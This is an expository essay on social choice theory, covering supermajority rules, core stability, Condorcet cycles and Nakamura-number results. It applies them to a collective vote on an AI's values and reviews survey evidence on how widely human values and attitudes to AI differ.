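| 9 | 9/10 | 91 | 12 | 10 |
| 99 | 99/100 | 100 | infinite | 1 |

A rule is safe in d dimensions if d is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. Schofield (1984) proved this in *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* for any voting game without veto players, which includes weighted votes. A finite list of outcomes is safe if its length is at most the Nakamura number minus 1. The same minimum Nakamura number is therefore enough for a list of d + 1 outcomes and for a continuous space of d dimensions, even though the space contains infinitely many outcomes.

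Convexity makes this possible, as the Euclidean case shows. Any finite set of points in d dimensions has a *centrepoint*, which is a point where every flat cut through it (a line on a map, a plane in three dimensions) has at least 1/(d + 1) of the points on each side, counting those on the cut itself. Suppose the outcome is the centrepoint of the voters' ideal points and somebody proposes a rival. The voters who prefer the rival are those on its side of the cut midway between the two. At least 1/(d + 1) of the voters are on the centrepoint's side, so at most d/(d + 1) can support the rival. A threshold above that share keeps the centrepoint unbeaten.

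A lower threshold would not be enough. For example, three equal blocs of 30 voters might have their favourite outcomes at the corners of a triangle, with the threshold set at 60, exactly two-thirds. Any outcome is off at least one side of the triangle. The blocs at the two ends of that side both prefer the point on it nearest to the outcome, so 60 people vote for the change. Every outcome therefore loses to some other outcome. At 61, a change needs support from all three blocs, and any move from a point in the triangle leaves at least one bloc no closer to its favourite. The core then contains the whole triangle, including each bloc's favourite. The same construction works in d dimensions, with d + 1 equal blocs at the corners of the corresponding figure, such as a tetrahedron in three dimensions.

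Crès and Tvede point out that with many dimensions, as with a long list of options, only a nearly unanimous electorate can overturn the status quo. But Greenberg's condition has to cover the worst profile of preferences. If voters' preferences are spread in a suitably regular way, a threshold of about 64 per cent is enough in any number of dimensions.

### Dividing a fixed stock

The redistribution that kept ten groups cycling works for any number of people when every split is possible. Suppose n people share a fixed stock of resources and each wants as much as possible. From any split, taking the largest share and dividing it equally among the other n − 1 people makes all of them better off. The core is therefore empty for any threshold of n − 1 or lower.

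Greenberg's formula gives the same answer. A split among n people has n − 1 dimensions, because the last share is whatever remains after the others. The threshold must then exceed (n − 1)/n of the voters, which is n − 1 people, so only unanimity guarantees a stable division. If eight billion people voted on how to divide the resources available to a superintelligence, and any group of all but one person could decide, no division would be stable. Under unanimity, every complete division is stable, even one that gives everything to a single person, because that person would veto any change.

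Small changes in preferences would not remove this instability either. By contrast, the cycle through ten outcomes in which 90 of 100 voters backed each step could break if one voter swapped two neighbouring outcomes. When ten people divide a stock, somebody always holds at least a tenth of it. Confiscating that share and splitting it equally among the other nine gives each of them at least a ninetieth of the stock, so a slight concern for the person who loses would not change their votes.

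A strong concern for fairness would make an equal split stable if enough voters shared it. At a threshold of n − 1 out of n votes, two people who put an equal split above everything else could block any departure from it. At two-thirds, just over a third of the voters would always be enough to block a departure, and often fewer would be, because some of the other voters would lose from it too.

### What a supermajority winner needs

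An outcome can be unbeaten without beating anything. Fiorina and Shepsle give an example with four voters and five options. Every voter ranks the fifth option third, and it ties with each of the others, two votes to two. The other four options form a cycle. Under simple majority rule the fifth option is the only member of the core, yet the group would choose it only if it was already in place when the voting began. Fiorina and Shepsle compare an ideal equilibrium to a black hole, which draws things in and never lets them go. A core outcome has only the second property, whereas a supermajority winner has both, because it can replace any other outcome in a single vote.

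That standard is very demanding in a continuous space. Let x be a supermajority winner with room to move in every direction. Suppose that each voter's satisfaction is a smooth and strictly concave function of the outcome, so the gains from moving in any one direction diminish. Now compare x with two neighbours, each the same small step away but in opposite directions. At least q voters must prefer x to each neighbour. There are only n voters, so at least 2q − n of them prefer x to both.

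Consider one of these voters. If their satisfaction were rising at x in either direction along the line that joins the neighbours, they would prefer a small enough step that way, so their satisfaction must be level along the line at x. Either x is the voter's ideal point, or the line is at right angles to the direction in which the voter most wants to move. Because the number of voters is finite, we can always choose a line that avoids every such right angle. Along that line, only voters whose ideal point is x can prefer x to both neighbours, so at least 2q − n voters must have exactly x as their ideal point.

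The required share of the electorate rises twice as fast as the threshold, from a fifth at 60 per cent to a third at two-thirds, half at three-quarters and four-fifths at 90 per cent. The number of dimensions does not affect this share, but people are much less likely to agree exactly on 99 settings than on one. Meeting the requirement is not enough to win. In the triangle with three blocs of 30, each corner is the ideal point of exactly a third of the voters, and each loses to some other outcome by 60 votes to 30.

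Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2022), in *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters*, prove the special case of simple majority rule with an even number of voters, where 2q − n is 2. If the core is a single point with room to move around it, that point cannot beat every rival unless it is the ideal point of at least two voters. For example, the crossing of the two lines in the four-voter square only ties with some of its near neighbours. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, show that with Euclidean preferences, a chain of majority votes can still lead to such a point from anywhere, under mild conditions on where the ideal points lie.

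The result is consistent with the compromise D being a supermajority winner at 60 votes out of 90 even though nobody ranked it first. D won because the ballot offered only three rivals. If outcomes varied smoothly, the ballot would also include slight variants of D, and D could beat all of them only if at least 30 people thought it exactly right.

The argument relies on tiny steps, so the result can depend on whether near-identical rivals count. It also does not apply to an outcome at the very edge of what is possible, or to voters whose preferences have kinks. Suppose that 60 of 90 Euclidean voters have ideal points within one unit of x. Each of them prefers x to any outcome more than two units away from it, so x gets at least 60 votes against any such rival, even if x is nobody's ideal point. A ballot that offered only clearly different outcomes could therefore have a supermajority winner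 even when the full space has none.

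## When disagreement still leaves a stable outcome

Greenberg's threshold is so high because it has to cover electorates that split into equal blocs at the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart. If the voters' ideal points are instead spread evenly across the triangle, a much lower threshold is enough. Their average ideal point is the triangle's centroid, and any straight line through the centroid leaves at least four-ninths of the area on each side. So no rival to that point can attract more than five-ninths of the voters, or 55.6 per cent, compared with two-thirds when the voters form blocs at the corners.

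### A spread of opinion without gaps

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved a general version of this result, extending one they had published in 1988. They assume first that if two voters both prefer x to y, so does every voter whose characteristics lie between theirs. Euclidean preferences satisfy this because a flat boundary separates the voters who prefer x from those who prefer y. They also assume that voters' ideal points fill a convex region, and that the density between any two points does not fall too far below the density at those points. An even spread qualifies, and so does one that thins out steadily from a single peak. Under these conditions, no rival can beat the mean voter's ideal point at a threshold of 64 per cent, in any number of dimensions.

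If voters are spread evenly over a convex region with d dimensions, the share who support a rival is always below 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d. The last column of the table gives the share that the threshold must exceed in Greenberg's result.

| Dimensions | Limit on a rival's support, even spread | Greenberg's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 75.0% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 90.0% |
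| 99 | 63.0% | 99.0% |

The formula comes from Grünbaum's inequality, by which any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of its volume on each side. The extreme case is a cone. Its centroid is 1/(d + 1) of the way up from the base, so a cut through it parallel to the base leaves a smaller cone d/(d + 1) times as tall, with (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume. As with a centrepoint, the cut midway between the mean ideal point and any rival leaves the centroid on the side of the voters who oppose the change, so their share is at least (d/(d + 1))^d. As d grows, that minimum falls towards 1/e, about 36.8 per cent, and the limit on the rival's support rises towards 63.2 per cent. Distant rivals do worse because the midway cut is further from the centroid. *A generalization of Grünbaum's inequality* (2024) gives the corresponding bounds for cuts away from the centroid.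 For uneven densities, Caplin and Nalebuff use a theorem by Prékopa and Borell to reduce the problem to one dimension.

The median can be a more stable choice than the mean. Suppose most people want an AI to give animals almost no weight, and the number who want more falls exponentially as the weight rises. If the AI used the mean weight, about 63 per cent of people would want less and vote to lower it, whereas the median would survive even under simple majority rule.

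The same smooth spread also rules out a supermajority winner. At a threshold of 64 per cent, such a winner would need 28 per cent of the voters to share exactly the same ideal point. Outcomes other than the mean can also survive. If ideal points lie evenly between 0 and 100 on one scale, a threshold of 64 per cent leaves every outcome from 36 to 64 unbeaten.

### When opinion forms blocs

Separate blocs violate the second assumption, because the density of voters falls to zero between them. Even a minority in blocs can matter. When voters are spread evenly across the nine-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, which has ten corners, the strongest rival to the mean ideal point attracts 61.3 per cent of them. Moving a tenth of the electorate into equal blocs at the corners raises that share to 64.1 per cent, and moving half raises it to 75.6 per cent.

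A society split into two equal camps can still have a very stable core, although one with ten separate value systems may have none. If each camp shares a single ideal point, every compromise on the line between the two points is unbeaten under simple majority rule, because no move away from it can please both camps.

With survey data, researchers could test for stability directly instead of assuming a shape for the distribution of ideal points. For Euclidean voters, stability depends on the smallest share of ideal points on either side of any flat cut through an outcome. Statisticians call this share halfspace depth, and *Data depth and floating body* (2018) notes its connection to Caplin and Nalebuff's problem. If the deepest point has a depth of 30 per cent, any threshold above 70 per cent leaves it unbeaten.

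Bundling issues together can also remove the instability. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) starts from Greenberg's worst case, with one voter at each corner, but restricts the ballot to platforms that vary along a few randomly chosen ideological dimensions. Voters are scattered almost symmetrically along these dimensions, and the majority needed to protect the mean voter's ideal falls towards 50 per cent as the number of underlying issues grows. The assumption that a few dimensions are enough has some support from the United States Congress, where two usually account for 80 to 95 per cent of the variation in votes. But the stability depends on the restricted ballot. A proposal outside it could still win over everyone but one voter, so the people who decide which platforms may stand also decide whether the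 result lasts.

Dividing a fixed stock is Greenberg's worst case with one person in each bloc, because each person's ideal point is the corner where they own everything. An equal split, which is the mean of those ideal points, is no safer than any other division.

### Random rankings of a short list

Opinion can also be so scattered that hardly any option beats another. Suppose a million people each rank ten options at random. In a contest between two options, each gets 500,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation of only 500. A threshold of 51 per cent requires 510,000 votes, which is 20 standard deviations above the average. In practice no option beats another, so all ten are in the core, but each has the support of only about half the voters against any rival.

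Results are very different under simple majority rule, because a lead of a few hundred votes is enough to win. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with three or more voters and random rankings, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially as the number of options grows. The proof divides the options into small separate groups, each with a fixed chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that no group contains one shrinks with each group added. In a large electorate, about 9 per cent of random three-option contests produce a cycle, so thirty options, split into ten groups of three, have at least a 60 per cent chance of containing one. A cycle need not empty the core, since another option may beat every member of the cycle.

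Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, used a different random model. A list of m options has m! possible rankings, and they treat every way of distributing the population over those rankings as equally likely. At a threshold share of τ, the probability of a cycle is then at most

m! × ((1 − τ)/0.4714)^(m!).

For long lists of options, this bound falls close to zero once τ exceeds 52.86 per cent, and Balasko and Crès conclude that cycles are rare above 53 per cent. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, pointed out that the bound proves nothing for short lists. At a threshold of 54 per cent, it is 5.2 for three options, 13.3 for four and 6.4 for five, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. It first becomes informative at six options, where it is about 0.000016. MacIver therefore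 simulated the short lists. With three options, about 6 per cent of profiles had a simple-majority cycle, and about a quarter of those still had one at 54 per cent. Making cycles rarer than one in a thousand required a threshold of 59 per cent for three options and 57 per cent for four.

These results support supermajority voting less than they appear to. *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules* (Tovey, 1997) shows that in Balasko and Crès's model, cycles become rare at every threshold above one half as the list of options grows, but "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare". Seven options can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and averaging over so many rankings leaves almost every contest close to a tie. The share of voters who prefer one option to another has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points around 50 per cent. A threshold of 53 per cent prevents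 cycles in this model because almost no option can reach it against another.

Real electorates don't rank options at random, and a large one will reflect any systematic lean in opinion. If 55 per cent of a population prefers A to B, so will very nearly 55 per cent of a million people drawn from it. Chance then hardly matters, and A beats B if the threshold is below 55 per cent but not if it is above.

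### How many dimensions a stable outcome can survive

Greenberg's theorem gives the number of dimensions in which every profile has an unbeaten outcome. In *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (1997), Saari asks when at least some profiles have an unbeaten outcome that survives any slight change in preferences. McKelvey and Schofield had offered an answer, but Jeffrey Banks found an error in their proofs. Saari assumes that the n voters have smooth, strictly convex preferences and that the threshold q is below unanimity. An unbeaten outcome at some voter's ideal point can then survive slight changes exactly when the number of dimensions is at most 2q − n.

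For Euclidean voters, an unbeaten outcome that is nobody's ideal point needs one dimension fewer, unless the threshold is n − 1, when the limit is again 2q − n. Other preferences sometimes allow slightly more at thresholds above three-quarters. With 35 voters and a threshold of 30, for example, the limit is 25 dimensions for an outcome at a voter's ideal point but 26 for one elsewhere. For 90 Euclidean voters, the guarantee and the possibility are far apart:

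| Threshold | Dimensions in which every profile has a core | Dimensions in which some robust profile has a core |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 30 |
| 61 | 2 | 32 |
| 81 | 8 | 72 |

A counting argument explains Saari's limit in the Euclidean case. Suppose the outcome in force is one voter's ideal point. In d dimensions, an opponent can draw a flat cut through it and d − 1 other ideal points, then tilt the cut slightly so that those d − 1 voters all fall on the side that favours a change. The remaining n − d voters lie on one side or the other, and the opponent can propose a move towards the side with more of them. The move wins at least (d − 1) + (n − d)/2 votes, rounded up, which reaches the required q as soon as d exceeds 2q − n.

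In Saari's political interpretation of the number, a minority of n − q voters must win over 2q − n members of the majority to reach the threshold of q, and each defector may be swayed by a different issue. The Catholic Church has required a two-thirds vote to elect a pope since 1179. To replace a pope under that rule, opponents would have to win over about half of his original supporters, which would take many separate grievances.

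With a threshold of only 50.01 per cent, half a million voters can have a robust core in 100 dimensions. With a two-thirds threshold and eight billion voters, Saari's limit is about 2.7 billion dimensions, so the number of issues alone would not rule out a stable choice of AI values. But even where a core is possible, it may be very unlikely. Saari's limit allows a core under simple majority rule in two dimensions with an even number of voters, yet Tovey (1991) proved in *The Instability of Instability* that the chance of a core in a randomly drawn electorate of this kind tends to zero as the number of voters grows. With 22 voters, the chance is already below 1 per cent.

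Dividing a stock among n people is a choice in n − 1 dimensions, which is more than 2q − n for every threshold q short of unanimity. The core is empty at exactly those thresholds, although Saari's theorem does not apply to purely selfish preferences because they are not strictly convex.

### Voters who ignore small gains

Reluctance to vote for small gains was enough to keep the centre of the three voters' triangle stable. To cover any arrangement of voters, Crès and Tvede measure reluctance as an angle. A Euclidean voter will support a small enough step from the current outcome in any direction less than 90 degrees from the direction of their ideal point. A more reluctant voter accepts only changes within a narrower cone. Crès and Tvede prove that an unbeaten outcome exists under simple majority rule if every voter's cone extends less than a certain angle from its axis. That angle is 60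 degrees in two dimensions and about 55 in three. It never falls below 45, so an unbeaten outcome exists in any number of dimensions if every cone extends less than 45 degrees from its axis.

The proof for 45 degrees uses the fact that any two majorities share a voter. If one majority prefers y to the current outcome and another prefers z, then y and z both lie in the shared voter's cone, so their directions from the current outcome are less than 90 degrees apart. A fixed-point theorem implies that if every outcome lost to some rival, at least one outcome would be an average of the rivals that beat it. That is impossible when the directions to those rivals are all less than 90 degrees apart, so some outcome must be unbeaten.

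For voters who judge by distance, a 45-degree cone means rejecting any change that brings the outcome less than 29 per cent closer to their ideal. That is a lot of reluctance to expect on a question as important as an AI's values, but less extreme electorates need far less. When Crès and Tvede scatter 1,000 ideal points at random over a sphere with very many dimensions, the mean ideal point is almost certainly stable if voters ignore improvements of less than about 0.05 per cent. Tovey found something similar for voters drawn from a centred population, which has a point such that any flat cut missing it leaves more than half the population on the point's side. If these voters reject changes that bring the outcome closer by less than some fixed distance, however small, stability is almost certain in a large enough electorate. If the population is off-centre, that distance has to exceed the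 radius of its yolk.

When people divide a stock, a coalition can easily gain too much for its members to ignore. If n people start with equal shares and q of them take everything, each of the q ends up with n/q times their original share. That is a gain of about 100 per cent when a bare majority is enough to win, 50 per cent when two-thirds must agree and 11 per cent when nine-tenths must agree. If voters ignored gains of less than 10 per cent, an equal split would be stable only at thresholds above about 91 per cent. If all but one of eight billion people had to agree, taking one person's share would increase each of the others' shares by only one part in eight billion, so even a very slight reluctance to change would keep the equal split stable.

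Crès and Tvede's random electorates look much more stable than this because their model measures each change relative to the voter's distance from their ideal. The voters' ideal points are almost at right angles to one another, just like those of people who each want the whole stock. But someone who doubles a one-eight-billionth share of the world's resources would surely notice the difference, while the model counts it as almost no improvement because they are still about as far from owning everything.

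Voters' reluctance to switch can also keep an outcome in place without adding support for it. Crès and Tvede count everyone who does not strictly prefer the rival as a vote for the status quo, including people who cannot compare the two. Under this rule, an AI's values could remain in place mainly because most voters found the alternatives too hard to judge.

### Voters who look ahead

People may also reject a change they like because of what could follow it. *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (Rubinstein, 1980) describes a voter who prefers b to the current outcome a, but refuses to vote for b if some third outcome c would beat b and the voter likes c less than a. An outcome is stable if no winning coalition would replace it when its members reason this way.

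In the cycle among A, B and C, with 90 voters and a threshold of 60, suppose A is in force and somebody proposes C. Thirty voters rank C first, A second and B last. They vote to keep A because B would beat C if C were adopted. B and C are stable for the same reason. When voters look ahead, the effect is the same as raising the threshold to 61, and it gives no more guidance about which option to choose.

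Rubinstein proves that a finite list of outcomes always contains a stable one if nobody is indifferent between any two. Let a be an outcome beaten by the fewest others, and suppose b beats it. At least as many outcomes beat b as beat a. Since b beats a but cannot beat itself, some outcome c must beat b without beating a. Every coalition large enough to install b therefore has a member who prefers a to c, and that member refuses because c could then replace b. A second theorem covers continuous outcomes when voters have strongly convex preferences and any two winning coalitions overlap. It holds however opinion is distributed.

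But such cautious voters can get stuck with an outcome that all of them dislike, as Rubinstein concedes. Add two outcomes, F and G, to the cycle:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | F | G | C |
| 30 | B | C | F | G | A |
| 30 | C | A | F | G | B |

Suppose G is in force and all 90 voters prefer F to G. A, B and C would each beat F by 60 votes to 30, and every voter ranks one of those three below G, so nobody votes for F for fear of ending up with that one. Proposals to move directly from G to A, B or C also fail, because each loses one of the two blocs it needs. The voters' caution makes little sense here, because the outcome each fears could win a majority against G just as easily as against F.

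When the same voters divide a stock, they will accept almost any division. Suppose that 90 people vote at a threshold of 60. Anyone who holds something can imagine a later vote in which the other 89 take everything they have, so they refuse every proposal, including those that would make them richer. Only people with nothing are willing to vote for a change. A division is therefore stable whenever at least 31 people hold something, because that leaves at most 59 votes for a change. This is true even if one person has almost the entire stock and the other 30 have very little.

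Both the stability and the caution depend on the possibility of another vote. Rubinstein compares the model to a legislature in which the lower house may replace a with b, and the upper house may then change b to c. If a vote on an AI's values were final, the 59 people with nothing would need only one person with a tiny share to join them in taking the rest, and that person wouldn't have to fear a later vote.

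## What surveys show about how far human values differ

When opinion is spread evenly, the average view is safe if replacing it takes 64 per cent of the vote, but when opinion is split into separate blocs, there may be no stable outcome. Surveys offer some evidence about which pattern real opinion resembles. They seldom ask people to rank whole futures. Most ask whether a single change would be good or bad, which in effect compares that change with the present.

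### Support for particular futures

Starting in early 2025, an amateur pollster paid a survey company to ask Americans unusual questions, typically 200 to 500 people at a time. One question was whether the world would be better or worse if everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well, with robots doing the rest. Two later versions were meant to remove possible objections. In one, magic supplied the goods and nobody lost anything. In the other, everyone earned ten times as much after inflation. The table shows these and several other results, in per cent.

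| Proposal | In favour | Opposed | No view | In favour, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from necessary work, with robots | 51 | 25 | 24 | 67 |
| The same freedom, with magic | 38 | 34 | 28 | 53 |
| Ten times the income for everyone | 39 | 19 | 42 | 67 |
| Space colonisation | 37 | 16 | 47 | 70 |
| Cognitive enhancement for all | 42 | 19 | 39 | 69 |
| Safe, cheap changes to anyone's appearance | 23 | 37 | 40 | 38 |
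| Building superintelligence | 6 | 75 | 19 | 7 |
| Building AI that improves itself | 12 | 69 | 19 | 15 |

Only one of these proposals had majority support, and only just. Opposition to superintelligence was much broader than support for anything on the list.

The same pollster asked people whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the option to change their minds. Sixty-six per cent said yes and 14 per cent said no. The question was about a personal choice, so the result doesn't establish a two-thirds majority for a particular future. When the pollster asked whether technology to greatly extend healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, 35 per cent said yes and 35 per cent said no.

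### What to do with the undecided

Freedom from necessary work has the support of 51 per cent of all respondents and 67 per cent of those with a view, so it would pass a two-thirds rule only if people without a view were excluded. That pass would be very uncertain, because the 67 per cent could be rounded up from just below two-thirds, and even with 500 respondents the margin of error is nearly five points either way.

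If a two-thirds rule ignores the undecided, a goal passes when it has at least twice as many supporters as opponents, however few people that is. Nearly half the respondents had no view on space colonisation, yet it passes this test more easily than freedom from work does.

Ignoring the undecided also removes the protection against cycles that a high threshold normally gives. Suppose that 30 of 90 voters prefer A to B but cannot compare C with either, another 30 prefer B to C but cannot compare A with either, and the last 30 prefer C to A but cannot compare B with either. On each pair, everyone with a view agrees, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A even if the rule requires unanimity among those with a view. If the threshold is a share of all 90 voters, each preference has only 30 votes, and no outcome beats another at any threshold above half. Nakamura's guarantee depends on including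 the undecided in the total, which in practice counts them against any change.

In international surveys, a majority can fall below half once the undecided are counted. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional data from the World Values Survey, a long-running series of interviews about beliefs and values. Interviewers in 24 countries, starting in 2024 or 2025, asked 40,960 people whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Of these, 19,389 said "good" and 14,414 said "bad". Those who said "good" made up 57 per cent of the people who chose either answer, but 47 per cent of the full sample. Another 4,730 people, more than a tenth of the sample, said they had not heard of AI.

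About 17 per cent of the sample gave neither answer. If the same proportion of voters were undecided in a worldwide vote, a proposal would need 81 per cent of the rest to reach two-thirds of all voters.

### How far wording moves the result

Support for freedom from work fell by 13 points when the survey wording replaced robots with magic, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance even with only 200 people per version. Among those with a view, support fell from 67 to 53 per cent. The first figure was less than half a point above two-thirds, so the drop was about thirty times that margin.

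Opposition to superintelligence depends less on how the question is worded. It fell from 75 to 69 per cent when the question described AI that improves itself, but stayed above two-thirds of all respondents.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a larger reversal in a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent straight to people and 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services.

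The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them. More than half of the respondents said they distrusted their government. If so, the answers are consistent, because respondents were judging who would deliver a benefit as well as the benefit itself. But an organiser could still get a clear win for services or a two-thirds vote for cash by choosing which question to ask.

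### What yes-or-no questions leave open

Even when two proposals are both popular, we may not know which would win a vote between them. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the main results of a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both.

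A pause and regulated development cannot both be current policy, and the published percentages are consistent with either one winning. The pause would win with at least 64 per cent if everyone who supports both preferred it, and regulated development would win with at least 73 per cent if they all preferred that instead.

Yes-or-no answers are also a poor guide to whole futures because a majority can support each feature of a future and still reject the combination. Suppose five people vote on a plan with three features. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each like a different feature and dislike the other two, while voters 4 and 5 like all three. Each feature has three supporters out of five. But if voters 1, 2 and 3 give the features equal weight, they vote against the plan, and it loses three to two.

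A majority of voters cannot dislike most of a plan's features if those features have average support of at least 75 per cent. If more than half the voters like fewer than half the features, average support is below 75 per cent even when all the other voters like every feature. The attractive futures in the amateur polls had between 37 and 51 per cent support, so a plan that combined them could be less popular than any of them.

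Asking people for their favourite future avoids the problem with packages. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, did this with twelve scenarios from the book *Life 3.0* and published results from 14,866 people who chose to take part. As the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* summarises them, one scenario relies on property rights to keep the peace between humans and superintelligences, and another abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income. In a third, an AI openly runs society under strict rules that most people welcome. In a fourth, a superintelligence interferes only to stop anyone building another.

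Self-selected respondents cannot be taken to represent a population, and even a representative survey would not show which future would win a vote against another if it asked only for people's favourites. A future that 20 per cent of people like best may be the last choice of the other 80 per cent. It is also possible for an option with few first-choice votes to beat every alternative head to head. In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, Nick Begich had the fewest first-choice votes of the three candidates, but voters' full rankings show that he would have beaten either of the others in a two-way race.

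### Two contests that surveys do measure

The Collective Intelligence Project asked people to choose between two futures in which AI handled most tasks. In a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", people would still have jobs, with shorter hours and better conditions. In a "Guaranteed Income Society", work would no longer be central to life. The jobs society was preferred by 52 per cent to 39, which gave it 57 per cent of those with a view. In North America the gap was narrower, at 47 to 41. Neither future reaches a threshold of 60 per cent, whether or not the undecided are included.

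The American survey of 2,000 adults allows a second comparison, because its answers about superhuman AI have a natural order. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, reports that 64 per cent opposed development under current conditions. This comprises 30 per cent who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34 per cent who would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable. The firm classed 16 per cent as ambiguous, and another 16 per cent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

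Suppose people prefer positions closer to their own. "Only once proven safe" then beats "never" by 66 per cent to 30, because everyone with a more permissive view prefers it to a ban. It beats any more permissive policy by at least 64 per cent to 32, because supporters of a ban prefer it to those policies. It is therefore a supermajority winner at a threshold of 60 per cent. It narrowly misses a threshold of two-thirds of all respondents in both contests. Among those with a view, its weaker result is 64 out of 96, exactly two-thirds.

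At least in the United States, people favor one position on AI over a short list of alternatives by nearly two to one. But that position is a condition for building the system, and people who agree on it may want completely different things from the system once it exists. They may also disagree about what would prove that the condition has been met.

### How often real rankings produce cycles

Political elections with ranked ballots hardly ever lack a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked three large collections and a set of online polls:

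| Source of rankings | Elections or polls | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The few cycles in the political data can be very close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The largest of these majorities was about 51 per cent of the vote. A threshold of 52 per cent would have broken the cycle and left all three candidates unbeaten.

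The online polls come from a free service that lets anyone set up a vote. Those with a Condorcet winner had nine options and 33 voters on average. Groups that small often tie, so some of the polls without a winner probably had ties rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) distinguishes ties from cycles in another mixed collection. In 86 per cent of cases, one option beat every rival. In another 8 per cent, an option tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option lost to another, so the core was empty under simple majority rule. For rankings of cities, the three figures were 37, 28 and 35 per cent.

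Elections may understate how likely cycles would be in a vote on AI futures. Parties and nomination rules cut the list to a handful of candidates before anyone votes, and much of politics runs along a single left-right scale. A ballot on futures could be much longer, and conflicts over who gets what would make cycles more likely.

Political elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, which is good evidence that majority cycles are rare. But a Condorcet winner may lead by only one vote in each head-to-head contest, so this record is no evidence that supermajority winners are common.

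### Differences between countries and within them

National differences in values have grown. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The variation between national averages increased for 27 of the 40 values they studied, most of all on questions that set personal freedom against obedience to the group. It rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, the gaps widened mainly in the earlier rounds and then levelled off.

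National averages can diverge even when the values of people in different countries still overlap. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, compared three large datasets, two covering more than 60 countries each, and found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* also found that the everyday examples people give of a value vary more within countries than between them in most cases.

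Two recent analyses of the World Values Survey reach different but compatible findings about how much nationality matters. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) finds that a change of country shifts the distribution of answers more than a change of gender, age, education or income. *DVMap* (2026) finds that religion, income or occupation predicts some kinds of values much better than country does. It also finds that on nearly half the questions, Americans' answers were spread almost as widely as an even three-way split, or more widely. Country can be the best general predictor of answers even if most of the disagreement is inside each country.

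This affects who should cast the votes. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), two scales account for about 71 per cent of the variation between societies. One runs from religious and traditional values to secular ones, and the other from security and conformity to self-expression. If governments voted in line with their national averages, and the options differed only along those two scales, any threshold above two-thirds would guarantee a stable outcome under Greenberg's conditions. The same guarantee would not extend to a vote of all the world's people, because individuals differ in many ways that national averages cancel out.

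Some evidence suggests that people with broadly different values do not hold opposing views on AI. Flanders and Nungsari grouped their respondents into eleven profiles based on their values and social position, but not their views on AI. Of the respondents who called AI either good or bad for humanity, the share who said good ranged from 49 per cent among "religious social traditionalists" to 62 per cent among "secular private-choice individualists". Differences between the profiles accounted for 0.7 per cent of the variation in individual answers. The best predictor was whether people thought that science and technology in general make the world better.

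That is evidence against a few solid blocs, each with its own view of AI. But a question with two answers cannot locate anyone's ideal point. Two people who both call AI good may want it to enforce opposite moral codes, and those codes would differ on the questions where countries have moved furthest apart.

Answers about specific AI behaviour also fall short of a worldwide supermajority. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that 46 per cent of people across 32 countries would trust an AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, on AI agents that carry out tasks for people, nearly half of the participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps.

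### Do people agree more on what to avoid?

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on what to aim for after AI matches human abilities, suggests that people agree more easily about disaster than about flourishing. Nearly every value system condemns mass suffering and extinction, but people disagree about what would make a future good.

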